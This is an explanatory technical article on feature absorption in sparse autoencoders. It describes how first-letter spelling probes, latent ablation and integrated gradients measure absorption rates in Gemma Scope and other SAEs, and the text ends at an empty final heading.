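# Measuring feature absorption in sparse autoencoders with first-letter spelling and other known hierarchies

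## What feature absorption is and why spelling is used to measure it

Feature absorption is a systematic error in sparse autoencoders, the small neural networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into units with a nameable meaning. A unit that appears to stand for a general concept, such as "this word starts with S", does not activate on some words that do start with S. On those words, a unit for something narrower, such as the word "short", represents the general concept as well as its own. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the error and introduced a first measure of it, using the simple task of naming a word's first letter.

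The error matters because the usual way of interpreting these units doesn't reveal it. People collect the passages on which a unit fires most strongly and look for what they share. When a unit for words starting with S has absorption, every example collected still starts with S, and the words it skips never appear. This does no harm with spelling, but someone might rely on a similar unit to flag deception or bias in a model and would have no list of the cases it misses.

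### Tokens, directions and latents

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network receives each token's number in that vocabulary, not its letters. It turns the number into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model used for most absorption measurements, an activation is a list of 2,304 numbers.

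The individual numbers in a model's activations rarely mean much on their own. Interpretability researchers often start instead from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. Under this hypothesis, the activation of a token that starts with S contains some amount of a "starts with S" vector. A feature is a concept that the model represents in this way. A model can represent far more features than its activations have dimensions if the directions overlap a little. This overlap, called superposition, is why researchers can't read off the features one coordinate at a time.

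A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It takes an activation $a$, computes a much longer list of values $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $f$ is a latent. The matrix $W_{enc}$ gives every latent an encoder direction, which decides when the latent fires and how strongly. $W_{dec}$ gives it a decoder direction, the vector it writes into the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ when it does fire. The two vectors $b$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is typically a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so that a latent is either off or on by some positive amount. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, give the standard training loss, which in the same symbols is

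$$\|a-\hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total latent activity, weighted by $\lambda$. Some newer designs, such as TopK SAEs, drop the second term and instead cap the number of latents that can fire.

A trained SAE's width is the number of latents in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number that fire on a token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released an open collection of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Chanin and colleagues did most of their work on the ones with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. One SAE they use repeatedly has a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 59, so well over 99% of its latents are off on a typical token.

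SAEs are trained without human labels. Researchers hope that a sparse description of an activation will also be readable, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. Karvonen and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and still offer no insight into the model. Absorption comes from a milder form of this mismatch between minimizing the loss and being interpretable.

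### How one latent comes to do the work of two

Two features form a hierarchy when the presence of one, the child, implies the presence of the other, the parent. The parent can also occur without the child. For example, "pig" implies "mammal", and "short" implies "starts with S".

A readable SAE would have one latent for the word "short" and another for tokens that start with S. Only the letter latent would fire on "sand", while both would fire on "short", and the reconstruction would be the sum of the directions they add. But the SAE can produce the same reconstruction of "short" with one active latent instead of two if the "short" latent adds the "starts with S" direction along with its own and the letter latent stays off. The letter latent still adds only the "starts with S" direction, but it now detects tokens that start with S and are not "short". This example comes from the SAE of width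 16,000 just mentioned, which reads layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Its latent 6510 fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where latent 1085, which tracks variants of that word, fires instead.

Training for sparsity favors absorption because absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without making reconstruction worse. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with two perpendicular features, a parent and a child, using a parameter $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect at every value of $\delta$. The sparsity penalty, before multiplying by its coefficient $\lambda$, is $p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$, where $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs that contain both features and $p_{10}$ is the share that contain only the parent. The penalty therefore falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, as long as the child sometimes occurs. The proof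 compares only SAEs that differ in $\delta$, and it assumes that features always appear at the same strength, so it doesn't predict how much absorption a real training run will produce.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million artificial activations, built from four features they had chosen. The features were mutually perpendicular unit vectors in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 appeared in 25% of the inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each, always at strength 1. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made feature 1 appear only together with feature 0, still in 5% of all inputs, and kept everything else the same. With this change, the latent for feature 0 did not activate when feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 reconstructed the directions of both features. The latents for features 2 and 3, which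 were outside the hierarchy, were unaffected.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post about the same set-up, reports that feature 0 alone activates its own latent at 0.99, while features 0 and 1 together activate that latent at 0 and the other at 1.42. The value 1.42 is roughly $\sqrt{2}$, the length of the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, as expected if a single latent writes both features. Two separate latents would each have needed an activation of about 1, for a total sparsity penalty of about 2. The latent for feature 0 never fires without that feature, so its precision is perfect, but it misses a fifth of the inputs that contain feature 0 because feature 1 is also present in those inputs.

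The effect also appears in less tidy examples, such as the post's case where ten features have to share nine dimensions and therefore overlap. Chanin and colleagues also find it in a twelve-feature version with a batch TopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty. If that SAE uses one fewer latent for a pair of features, it can use another latent to improve the reconstruction elsewhere. If the parent's strength varies, or the child sometimes occurs without the parent, absorption can be partial, meaning that the parent's latent still fires but too weakly.

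### Feature splitting and ordinary misses

A general latent can also split harmlessly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE is replaced by several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, "math" might become "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues found a layer 0 Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase l and another for tokens that start with a capital L. Each latent follows a rule that a person can state, and together they can detect the letter.

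Absorption is harder to repair than ordinary splitting. It leaves a latent for "starts with L, with exceptions" and scattered others, such as one for "lion" that mixes the animal with the letter. To rebuild the L detector, one would have to find every such latent. Chanin and colleagues class absorption as a problematic form of splitting, which fairly describes how it arises, but its practical consequences are quite different.

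The letter latent might also miss an S-word without absorption, because its encoder direction is slightly off or the signal falls just short of the level at which the latent turns on. If no other latent makes up the loss, the "starts with S" direction is missing from the reconstruction. Low recall, meaning that a latent fires on too few of the cases it should cover, is therefore not proof of absorption. Chanin and colleagues find low recall across many SAEs, especially the sparsest, and offer absorption as a partial explanation.

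*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption more broadly. It treats concepts as sets of inputs and counts as absorption any case in which the parent's latent fails to fire on a part of the child concept that has nonzero weight in the data, whether or not another latent carries the parent's direction on those inputs. This makes the mathematics cleaner, but it also includes ordinary misses. The spelling tests use the stricter sense, so they have to detect both an inactive or weak parent latent and a different latent that makes up for it.

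### Why first letters

To detect when a latent fails to fire, we need to know when it should fire, and for most concepts nobody knows this exactly. Whether a passage is deceptive, for example, is a matter of judgement, so when a supposed deception latent stays off on a passage labelled deceptive, the label may be incorrect. First letters avoid this problem because a few lines of code can label every alphabetic token in a vocabulary, with no borderline cases. The hierarchy is also certain, since the token "short" always starts with S, and it includes many potential child features. GPT-J, an older open model, has 46,893 purely alphabetic tokens, of which 4,266 begin with S.

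Labels would be of little use if the model didn't represent letters, and it might not, since it receives text as tokens rather than letters. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, showed that GPT-J's token embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the model, contain information about letters. They trained small nonlinear networks on these embeddings to predict whether a token contains a given letter, and the networks did well. Watkins and Bloom (2023), in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, got nearly the same results with linear probes, much simpler classifiers that each learn one direction and measure how far an activation points along it.

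Watkins and Bloom also explain why they tested the first letter of a word rather than whether a letter appears anywhere in it. They wanted a question that the model could answer with a single token, so that they could later intervene on its internals and watch one prediction change. When they asked GPT-J whether a word contained a certain letter, it tended to answer yes to everything, even for words it could spell out. It did much better on first letters, naming the right one for about 96.7% of tokens. A method that picked the closest of 26 probe directions was right for about 98.7%. Joseph Bloom later co-wrote the absorption paper.

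Newer models can do the task too. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, had four models of about seven billion parameters spell out single tokens. All four got the first character right more than 94% of the time, but accuracy fell at later positions. A linear classifier could not extract characters from these models' embeddings, so Hiraoka and Inui had to use nonlinear ones. This is in tension with the earlier work, but the two studies used different models and scored their classifiers differently. Hiraoka and Inui tested theirs on tokens held out of training, whereas Watkins and Bloom scored theirs over the whole alphabetic vocabulary, which probably inflated their accuracy.

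The disagreement has little effect on the absorption measurements, because Chanin and colleagues probe the residual stream inside the model rather than the embeddings, and they test on a held-out fifth of the tokens. Gemma-2-2B names first letters accurately for both short and long tokens, although its accuracy at spelling whole tokens drops with length. No Gemma Scope SAE has latents that match the linear probe on the first-letter task. This comparison makes spelling useful because when the probe detects S in an activation and the letter latent stays off, the information was available and the SAE is at fault, not the model.

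### The limits of a spelling test

Chanin and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 22 September 2024. Their evidence then came from one model and one SAE design, and they asked for examples that didn't involve letters. The later version, which NeurIPS scheduled as an oral presentation for 4 December 2025, adds the toy model, the proof, and SAEs for two more models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They report absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, but all their measurements on real models still concern first letters.

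The case that absorption exists is strong, but it doesn't establish how often absorption occurs outside spelling. The theory gives reason to expect it wherever one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal" and "three" implies "number", and such pairs are common. But the theory does not predict how often it occurs, and rates measured on spelling may not generalize because first letters are unusual parent features. The latents that absorb them are mostly tied to a single word, and the correct label depends only on the token. "Mammal", by contrast, has categories both above and below it, and whether a text is about a mammal can depend on context.

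*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports absorption in SAEs trained on visual data, which is evidence that the problem extends beyond spelling. But an absorption rate averaged over 26 letters can't be used as the rate for animals, let alone for deception. The spelling method is also harder to apply to deception because it starts with a probe, and training a probe requires reliable labels.

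## Labelling tokens, training probes and finding the letter latents

Before counting absorbed tokens, researchers need to know which tokens start with S, which direction in the model's activations represents S, and which latent should detect it. Chanin and colleagues developed a procedure for this, and Karvonen and colleagues kept it almost unchanged when they made absorption a benchmark metric. The ablation test and the projection test both use its results.

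### Tokens and prompts

The procedure uses the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, in either case, with an optional space in front. The space matters because a vocabulary often has separate tokens for the same word with and without a space before it. The rule excludes tokens with numbers, punctuation or accented letters, but keeps word fragments and foreign words written in plain letters. Each token's label is its first letter regardless of case, so "lion" and "Lion" both count as L.

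The researchers place each token in a short prompt that the model should complete with the token's first letter. One prompt has the lines "tartan has the first letter: T" and "mirth has the first letter: M", followed by "dog has the first letter:", for which the correct completion is D. They record the activation at "dog" rather than at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. SAEBench uses the same wording, and the settings in a 2025 results file on Hugging Face put the reading point six tokens from the end, at the word being spelled.

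Gemma processes text from left to right, so the activation at "dog" can depend on the solved examples before it but not on the words after it. Those examples may make spelling information more prominent than usual. An SAE might represent the letter differently in ordinary prose, which the absorption measurements don't cover.

### One probe per letter

Chanin and colleagues train the probes on 80% of the tokens and hold out the other 20% for testing. Each letter gets its own logistic regression probe, which turns an activation $a$ into a probability:

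$$P(\text{starts with S}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each of the activation's 2,304 numbers, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts both until the probability is high for tokens that start with S and low for the rest. The vector $w$, scaled to length 1, is the probe direction, and both absorption tests treat it as the true direction of "starts with S".

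The probes depend on the model and layer but not on the SAE, so one set of 26 works for every SAE trained on that layer. On a single consumer graphics card, Karvonen and colleagues needed about 33 minutes to prepare the absorption evaluation and then about 26 minutes for each SAE of width 16,000.

The held-out accuracy of these probes may slightly overstate how well they generalise to new words. The vocabulary contains several variants of many words, such as "short" and "SHORT", and unless the split keeps them together, variants of the same word will end up in both the training and test sets. This matters less here because the probe only has to find the right direction.

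Both tests count only the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. If the letter latent stays off on a token and the probe also misses the S, the activation may not contain the letter, or the model may store it in a form that no single direction captures. Karvonen and colleagues call it "unfair" to expect the letter latents to succeed on such a token.

This restriction leaves plenty of tokens in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. In the results on Hugging Face, the probes get about 33,000 tokens right at layer 0, 32,700 at layer 12 and 31,900 at layer 23. A token's first letter therefore stays readable at its own position almost to the end of the model.

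### Finding the letter latent

Three measures describe how well a latent detects a letter such as S:

- Precision is the share of the tokens on which the latent fires that really do start with S.
- Recall is the share of the tokens starting with S on which the latent fires.
- F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and is high only when both are.

The simplest way to find the S latent is to compute the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder direction and the probe direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a real match is easy to spot. Chanin and colleagues found one clear outlier for each letter, or at most a couple. Choosing the latent with the highest similarity for each letter gives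 26 letter latents.

The other method uses the latents' activations rather than their directions. It trains a logistic regression on all the latents at once, with an L1 penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful latents towards zero. The 1-sparse probe uses the latent with the largest positive weight.

The two methods gave nearly identical F1 scores across the SAEs of layers 0 to 9, and Chanin and colleagues suspect that any reasonable method would usually pick the same latent. Their comparison averages over the letters, so it could hide a disagreement about a single letter. They use encoder similarity to pick single latents because it takes less computation, and sparse probing when a letter may have several latents.

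They also tested whether the model uses the latents they had picked. They set the latent for a token's true first letter to zero and set the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its average value on that letter's tokens. If the model uses these latents to identify the first letter, it should now name the new one. The edit had a substantial effect on average with the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, but it completely changed the answer for some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce such failures because another latent would still encode the true letter, but the experiment doesn't show whether absorption was the cause.

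### Letters with more than one latent

When a letter has split into several readable latents, all of them belong in the main set. Chanin and colleagues find them with k-sparse probes. They rank the latents by the size of their weights in the penalised regression, keep the top $k$, and train an ordinary logistic regression on those alone. They raise $k$ one step at a time, up to 15 (10 in SAEBench), and add each latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03 to the main set.

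In the layer 0 SAE with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 105, lowercase l and capital L have separate latents (7112 and 7657). A probe that uses both latents has an F1 about 0.08 higher than a probe that uses one, and each further latent adds less than 0.01. For N, no extra latent in the same SAE adds as much as 0.01. Chanin and colleagues report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 for the increase in F1 detects splits well, and they chose 0.03 as roughly the middle of that range.

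The rule separates splitting from absorption by size. A split latent covers a large part of a letter's tokens, whereas an absorbing latent usually covers the variants of one word. Suppose the first latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.80. To raise F1 by 0.03, a second latent has to raise recall to about 0.85 by covering another 5% of the letter's tokens. A latent that covers another 3% raises F1 by too little and can count as absorbing, even if the tokens it covers are easy to describe, such as "surnames that start with S".

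The number of main latents varies between letters and between SAEs. The three Hugging Face files all describe Matryoshka SAEs with a width of 32,768. Matryoshka SAEs learn broad and narrow latents together. At layer 0, five letters have two main latents. At layer 12, every letter has one, and at layer 23, eight letters have more than one. The table shows four letters and gives, in brackets, the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

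| Letter | Layer 0 | Layer 12 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 latents (2,892) | 1 latent (2,860) | 4 latents (2,827) |
| E | 1 latent (1,581) | 1 latent (1,537) | 2 latents (1,564) |
| L | 2 latents (1,188) | 1 latent (1,181) | 1 latent (1,141) |
| X | 1 latent (102) | 1 latent (103) | 1 latent (109) |

Across Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues find more splitting in sparser SAEs.

### How well single latents classify letters

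Chanin and colleagues chose a latent for each letter and compared these latents with the probes in every layer, using the Gemma Scope SAEs of widths 16,000 and 65,000. The latents performed worse than the probes, by widely varying amounts. Even latent 6510, the fairly good S latent in the layer 3 SAE, has an F1 of only 0.81.

SAEs with a low L0 tend to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, so the latents are usually right when they fire but miss many words that start with their letter. At a high L0, recall tends to be high and precision low, because the latents also fire on many words that start with other letters. Many SAEs are extreme in one direction or the other, so the researchers use F1 as their main measure. On average, F1 is highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers.

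The best L0 differs by letter, so these averages don't give one best setting. In layers 0 to 9, Z does best at the lowest L0 available, while other letters do best at around 30 to 50. The rarity of Z probably explains much of this. Of the roughly 32,700 tokens that the layer 12 probes classify correctly, only 242 start with Z. A Z latent that fired on all 242 and on 1% of the other tokens would have about 325 false positives, so its precision would be below one half. An S latent with the same false positive rate would have a precision of about 0.9. Rare letters therefore need a latent that seldom fires by mistake, and low-L0 SAEs are more likely to have one.

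The probe learned this task from labels, whereas the SAE had no labels and was never trained to spell, so one could object that comparing them is unfair. Chanin and colleagues reply that they are testing an interpretation. Anyone who looked at the passages on which latent 6510 fires would conclude that it detects words starting with S, and they test whether that conclusion holds. The reply is sound, but it means a low F1 shows only that "starts with S" is a poor description of the latent, and doesn't show that the SAE has lost the first-letter information.

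The same kind of gap appears with other concepts, such as toxicity. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino (2026), in *ProbeSAE*, call the difference between an ordinary linear probe and a sparse probe on SAE latents the "concept faithfulness gap". They try to narrow it by fine-tuning SAEs with labels, which gives up the advantage of training without them.

### How early mistakes affect the absorption figures

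A weak probe distorts the results because its direction is partly wrong, so a latent can appear to carry the letter when it doesn't, or appear not to when it does. A weak probe also removes tokens from the count, probably the harder ones. SAEBench's settings include a minimum F1 of 0.6 for the probes, which is low for a direction that the tests treat as ground truth. The risk is greater in small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption and other metrics based on labelled concepts followed quite different patterns in Pythia-160M than in Gemma-2-2B, and they suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as spelling less robustly.

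A missed split looks like absorption. If the main set for L contained latent 7112 but not 7657, the main latent would be off on tokens with a capital L while another latent supplied the L direction. The tests would report absorption when the latents had only split harmlessly between upper and lower case. A threshold that is too low causes the opposite error, because absorbing latents join the main set and the absorption isn't counted.

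Choosing the wrong main latent can distort the results even more, and the results alone may not reveal the mistake. In the layer 0 results, E and O have one main latent each, and SAEBench attributes an average of 76% of the E direction and 84% of the O direction to other latents. Absorption may be severe for these letters, but the chosen latents may also be poor ones, or each letter may have split into many latents that each add less than 0.03 to F1. Telling these explanations apart would require inspecting the latents.

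Rare letters make the figures less stable. At layer 12, a second latent might need to cover 5% of a letter's tokens, which is 143 tokens for S but only about five for X, so a few tokens can decide whether a latent joins the main set for X. The overall score in the layer 12 file is a plain average of the 26 letters' scores, so the 103 tokens for X count as much as the 2,860 for S, and each X token has about 28 times the weight of an S token.

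Chance can also affect the preparation, for example in how the tokens are split between training and testing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin measured how much SAEBench's scores vary across random seeds for the same SAE.

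## Testing for absorption by removing latents

To tell absorption from an ordinary miss, Chanin and colleagues remove latents from the model's activation and measure how much worse the model becomes at naming the letter. They first did this by hand for a single word, then automated the test to compute an absorption rate for each letter.

### The missing S in "short"

Chanin and colleagues ran the layer 3 SAE on a prompt containing the words "short", "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax". The SAE's S latent, 6510, fired on all of these words except "short", where latent 1085 fired instead.

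The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the activation must contain the information that the word starts with S. But latent 6510 could have failed to detect it. We would expect a latent for the word "short" to fire on that word whether or not it also encoded the first letter.

The next step was to check how much of the S direction latent 1085 adds. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the words it detects. If decoder directions have length 1, a latent adds an amount of the S direction equal to its activation times this similarity. So if latent 6510 fires at strength $x$ on "snake", it adds $0.52x$, while latent 1085 adds $0.12 \times 5x = 0.60x$ on "short". The reconstruction of "short" therefore gets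 about as much of the S direction from latent 1085 as other S-words get from latent 6510.

This makes an ordinary miss unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model uses what latent 1085 writes. A classifier learned the probe direction from labels, and the model might rely on something else when it spells.

### How to remove a latent

Latents are part of the SAE, not the language model, so the researchers first have to insert the SAE into the model. At the word to be spelled, they replace the activation $a$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{a}$. The reconstruction is imperfect, so this alone would change the model's answers. To prevent that, they add back the difference, $e = a - \hat{a}$, which they call the SAE error term. The later layers then receive $\hat{a} + e = a$, and the model behaves exactly as before.

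Setting latent $i$ to zero now takes away only what that latent wrote:

$$a' = a - f_i\,d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the latent's activation and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. Removing a latent (ablation) means subtracting one vector from the residual stream at one token.

The error term also keeps ordinary misses out of the results. If the SAE fails to capture the S direction, that direction is missing from $\hat{a}$ and must be in $e$, which ablation doesn't change. The model can then still use $e$ to identify the letter, whichever latent the researchers remove.

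They measure the damage with the model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Their metric is the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25:

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{j \neq y} g_j$$

In this formula, $g_j$ is the logit of capital letter $j$ at the end of the prompt, and $y$ is the correct letter. A latent's ablation effect is the change in $m$ when it is removed, so a negative effect means that removing the latent made the correct letter less likely relative to the wrong ones. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts in the opposite order, but its text and plots use this sign.) Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, when $m$ falls by 1, the probability of the correct letter relative to a typical wrong one falls by a factor of about 2.7.

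One could instead subtract the highest logit among the wrong letters:

$$m_{max} = g_y - \max_{j \neq y} g_j$$

This version would change more if an ablation made the model confident in one particular wrong letter. Chanin and colleagues computed absorption rates with both this version and the average for layers 0 to 3, and the curves had nearly the same shape. They kept the average, which gives slightly lower rates.

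### Which part of latent 1085 matters

Removing latent 1085 from "short" lowered $m$ by more than 6, which cuts the relative probability of the correct letter by a factor of about 400. No other latent had nearly as large an effect, and most of the other effects were well below 0.5. The model's answer therefore depended on something that latent 1085 contributes.

That something need not have been the S direction. Latent 1085 also carries whatever else the model represents about "short", including which word it is, and later layers might recall the spelling from the word's identity. To test this, Chanin and colleagues split off the part of the latent's decoder direction that lies along the probe direction $p$:

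$$d_\perp = d - (d \cdot p)\,p$$

They then repeated the ablation with only the remainder, $d_\perp$. The ablation no longer had a significant effect, and latent 1085 disappeared from the plot of the most influential latents, even though the remainder is nearly the whole vector. With a cosine similarity of 0.12, the probe component makes up only about 1.4% of the vector's squared length ($0.12^2 \approx 0.014$).

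Removing the whole latent has a large effect, but removing everything except its probe component has almost none, so the effect must come from the probe component. A more direct check would be to remove only the probe component. Still, the result is hard to explain unless latent 1085 has taken over representing the S in "short". It also supports using the probe direction as a reference, since the model's answer depends on that direction here.

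### From one word to an absorption rate

Repeating this by hand for thousands of tokens and hundreds of SAEs would be impractical. Exact ablation is also slow, because researchers must rerun the rest of the model for every latent they remove. An SAE with an L0 of 59 would need about 59 extra runs per token, even if they skipped inactive latents.

Chanin and colleagues use a faster approximation called integrated gradients. A gradient gives the slope of $m$ with respect to every latent at once, meaning how much $m$ would change if each activation changed slightly. The slope at one point can mislead, because $m$ may change quickly near zero and level off later. Integrated gradients therefore averages the slopes along a path from a starting point to the latents' actual values. With a starting point of zero, to match ablation, the estimated effect of removing latent $i$ is

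$$\text{effect}_i \approx -f_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}(\alpha f)\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha f$ stands for all the latents scaled down by a factor $\alpha$. The estimate would be exact if each latent affected $m$ independently and the model's later layers added up the effects. Real models are less simple, so it can differ from true ablation.

A token counts as absorbed if it meets four conditions:

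1. The probe classifies it correctly.
2. None of the letter's main latents fires.
3. The latent with the most negative effect has a cosine similarity with the probe direction above 0.025.
4. That latent's effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate for a letter is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens of that letter that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

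If a letter has more than 200 misses (tokens that meet the first two conditions), the researchers test a random sample of 200 and estimate the total from it. This saves time on common letters and doesn't affect rare ones like X.

Chanin and colleagues chose both thresholds by looking at examples, picking values near the middle of a range that they expected to give similar results. The similarity threshold is mainly a quick filter that avoids running ablations on latents unrelated to the letter. They think almost any value between 0 and 0.05 would work, since most of the absorbing latents they found have a similarity of about 0.05 to 0.15.

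This filter is weak on its own. The similarity between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so roughly one random direction in nine would pass a threshold of 0.025. If the 59 active latents pointed in random directions, six or seven would pass. The absorbing latent in "short" has a similarity of 0.12, far higher than chance would produce, but a similarity of 0.03 could arise by chance.

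The required lead of 1.0 has more effect on which cases count as absorption. Chanin and colleagues say that any value between 0.5 and 3.0 should work equally well, and the "short" latent, with an effect above 6, would pass at any of these. They wanted to show that absorption exists in real models, so they aimed to count only the clearest cases, in which one latent dominates.

The automatic test doesn't repeat the case study's step of projecting out the probe direction. A word latent with a chance similarity of 0.03 to the probe could therefore count as absorbing because later layers recall the spelling from the word's identity. Most detections probably don't have this problem, since typical absorbing latents have a higher similarity, but only the case study rules it out.

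### A worked example with an invented letter

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens for some letter, and the letter has two main latents. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) At least one of the main latents fires on 700 of the tokens, which leaves 300 misses. The researchers draw 200 of them at random and estimate the ablation effects for each. Four of the sampled tokens look like this:

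| Token | Largest effect | Next effect | Similarity of top latent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.2 | −0.3 | 0.09 | Absorbed |
| B | −3.1 | −2.8 | 0.11 | Not counted: lead is only 0.3 |
| C | −3.0 | −0.4 | 0.01 | Not counted: similarity is too low |
| D | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.06 | Not counted: lead is only 0.1 |

Token A resembles "short". Token B may also be a case of absorption, but the effect is split between two latents. For token C, the model depends on a latent that writes almost none of the letter direction, so the model may be using the word's identity. Token D looks like an ordinary miss, because no single latent matters much.

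If 60 of the 200 sampled tokens meet all four conditions, the estimated number of absorbed tokens is $300 \times 60/200 = 90$, and the absorption rate is $90/1000 = 0.09$. Sampling adds little uncertainty here, because another random sample would usually give a rate between about 0.08 and 0.10.

The main latents miss 30% of the tokens in this example, but the test counts only 9 percentage points of that as absorption. The other 21 points are a mixture of cases like B, C and D, and the rate doesn't separate them. Two SAEs can therefore have the same absorption rate even when one has a much more reliable letter latent than the other.

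A bad latent can also have a low absorption rate. If a main latent fired on every token in the vocabulary, it would never miss a word that starts with its letter, so its absorption rate would be zero despite being useless for detecting that letter. The rate therefore needs to be read alongside the latent's precision.

### How much absorption the test finds

Chanin and colleagues applied the test to hundreds of SAEs, mostly Gemma Scope SAEs of widths 16,000 and 65,000 in layers 0 to 17. The absorption rates, averaged over letters, range from near zero to about 0.3. Rates are higher in sparser SAEs and in wider ones.

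The absorption rate falls at high L0, which fits the theory that SAEs absorb features to use fewer active latents. But letter latents in high-L0 SAEs also tend to fire on too many words, which leaves fewer misses that could count as absorption and may explain part of the fall. The rate alone can't show how much each cause contributes.

In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the blogger kubadvorak reports the same trend in an independent rerun. In Gemma Scope SAEs of width 16,000 at layer 12, the first-letter absorption rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445. The post doesn't specify which absorption test produced these rates. It was probably the ablation test, because the post's other spelling results from that test are similar in size, while those from the projection test are many times larger.

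Chanin and colleagues don't separately explain the effect of width, but a likely explanation is that a larger dictionary has room for more latents tied to single words. A narrow SAE may have no latent for "short", so nothing can absorb the starts-with-S feature on that token. This is a problem for improving SAEs by making them bigger, because the extra latents that capture finer concepts also make the general ones less reliable.

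Absorption shows no obvious trend across layers 0 to 17. It varies widely by letter, and the letters most affected in one SAE may not be the most affected in another. A low average therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular letter latent is safe to use. Someone who needed to detect words starting with S would have to measure absorption for S in the SAE they planned to use. Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing an SAE's size or sparsity isn't enough to solve the problem.

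The Gemma Scope results all come from one model family and one SAE design, JumpReLU, in which a latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. To test whether absorption depends on that design, Chanin and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the early layers of two other models. They trained SAEs with the standard L1 penalty on Qwen2 0.5B, and both L1 and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B.

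| | Qwen2 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | First 8 | First 8 |
| Training data | 500 million tokens | 500 million tokens |
| L0 | 25 to 50 | 27 to 110 |
| Explained variance | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.89 |

The table describes the L1 SAEs. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Absorption appeared in both models and with both SAE designs, so the Gemma results can't be peculiar to JumpReLU or to Google's training methods.

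These experiments can't show whether one design absorbs less than another, because Chanin and colleagues had limited computing power, trained only a few of these SAEs, and aimed only to show that absorption occurs in each design. The thresholds also don't carry over perfectly between models. A lead of 1.0 in the logits may be large for one model and modest for another. Qwen2 0.5B's activations have only 896 dimensions, so more than one in five random directions would pass the similarity threshold, compared with about one in nine for Gemma-2-2B.

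### Why the test stops at layer 17

The model has to copy the letter from the position of the word, such as "dog", to the final position, where it gives its answer. Attention, the part of each layer that copies information between tokens, does this. After attention has copied the letter, changing it at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer.

Chanin and colleagues located this step with activation patching, which means replacing the activation at a chosen layer and position with one from another run and measuring how the answer changes. On a sample prompt, Gemma-2-2B moved the first-letter information away from the word's position around layer 18. After that layer, ablations at the word's position have little effect, so the test would detect almost no absorption in any SAE, however bad its letter latents were.

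This means the ablation test can't be used in the model's last eight layers, even though probes can still detect the letter at the word's own position there. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in these layers, but they can't use ablation to show that the model depends on the absorbing latents. Anyone testing another model or task would have to find the cutoff again, and an ablation rate of zero means little without it.

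Karvonen and colleagues avoided this limit in SAEBench by replacing ablation with projections onto the probe direction. Unlike ablation, projection does not provide evidence that the model uses the absorbing latent's output.

### What the test requires of the model

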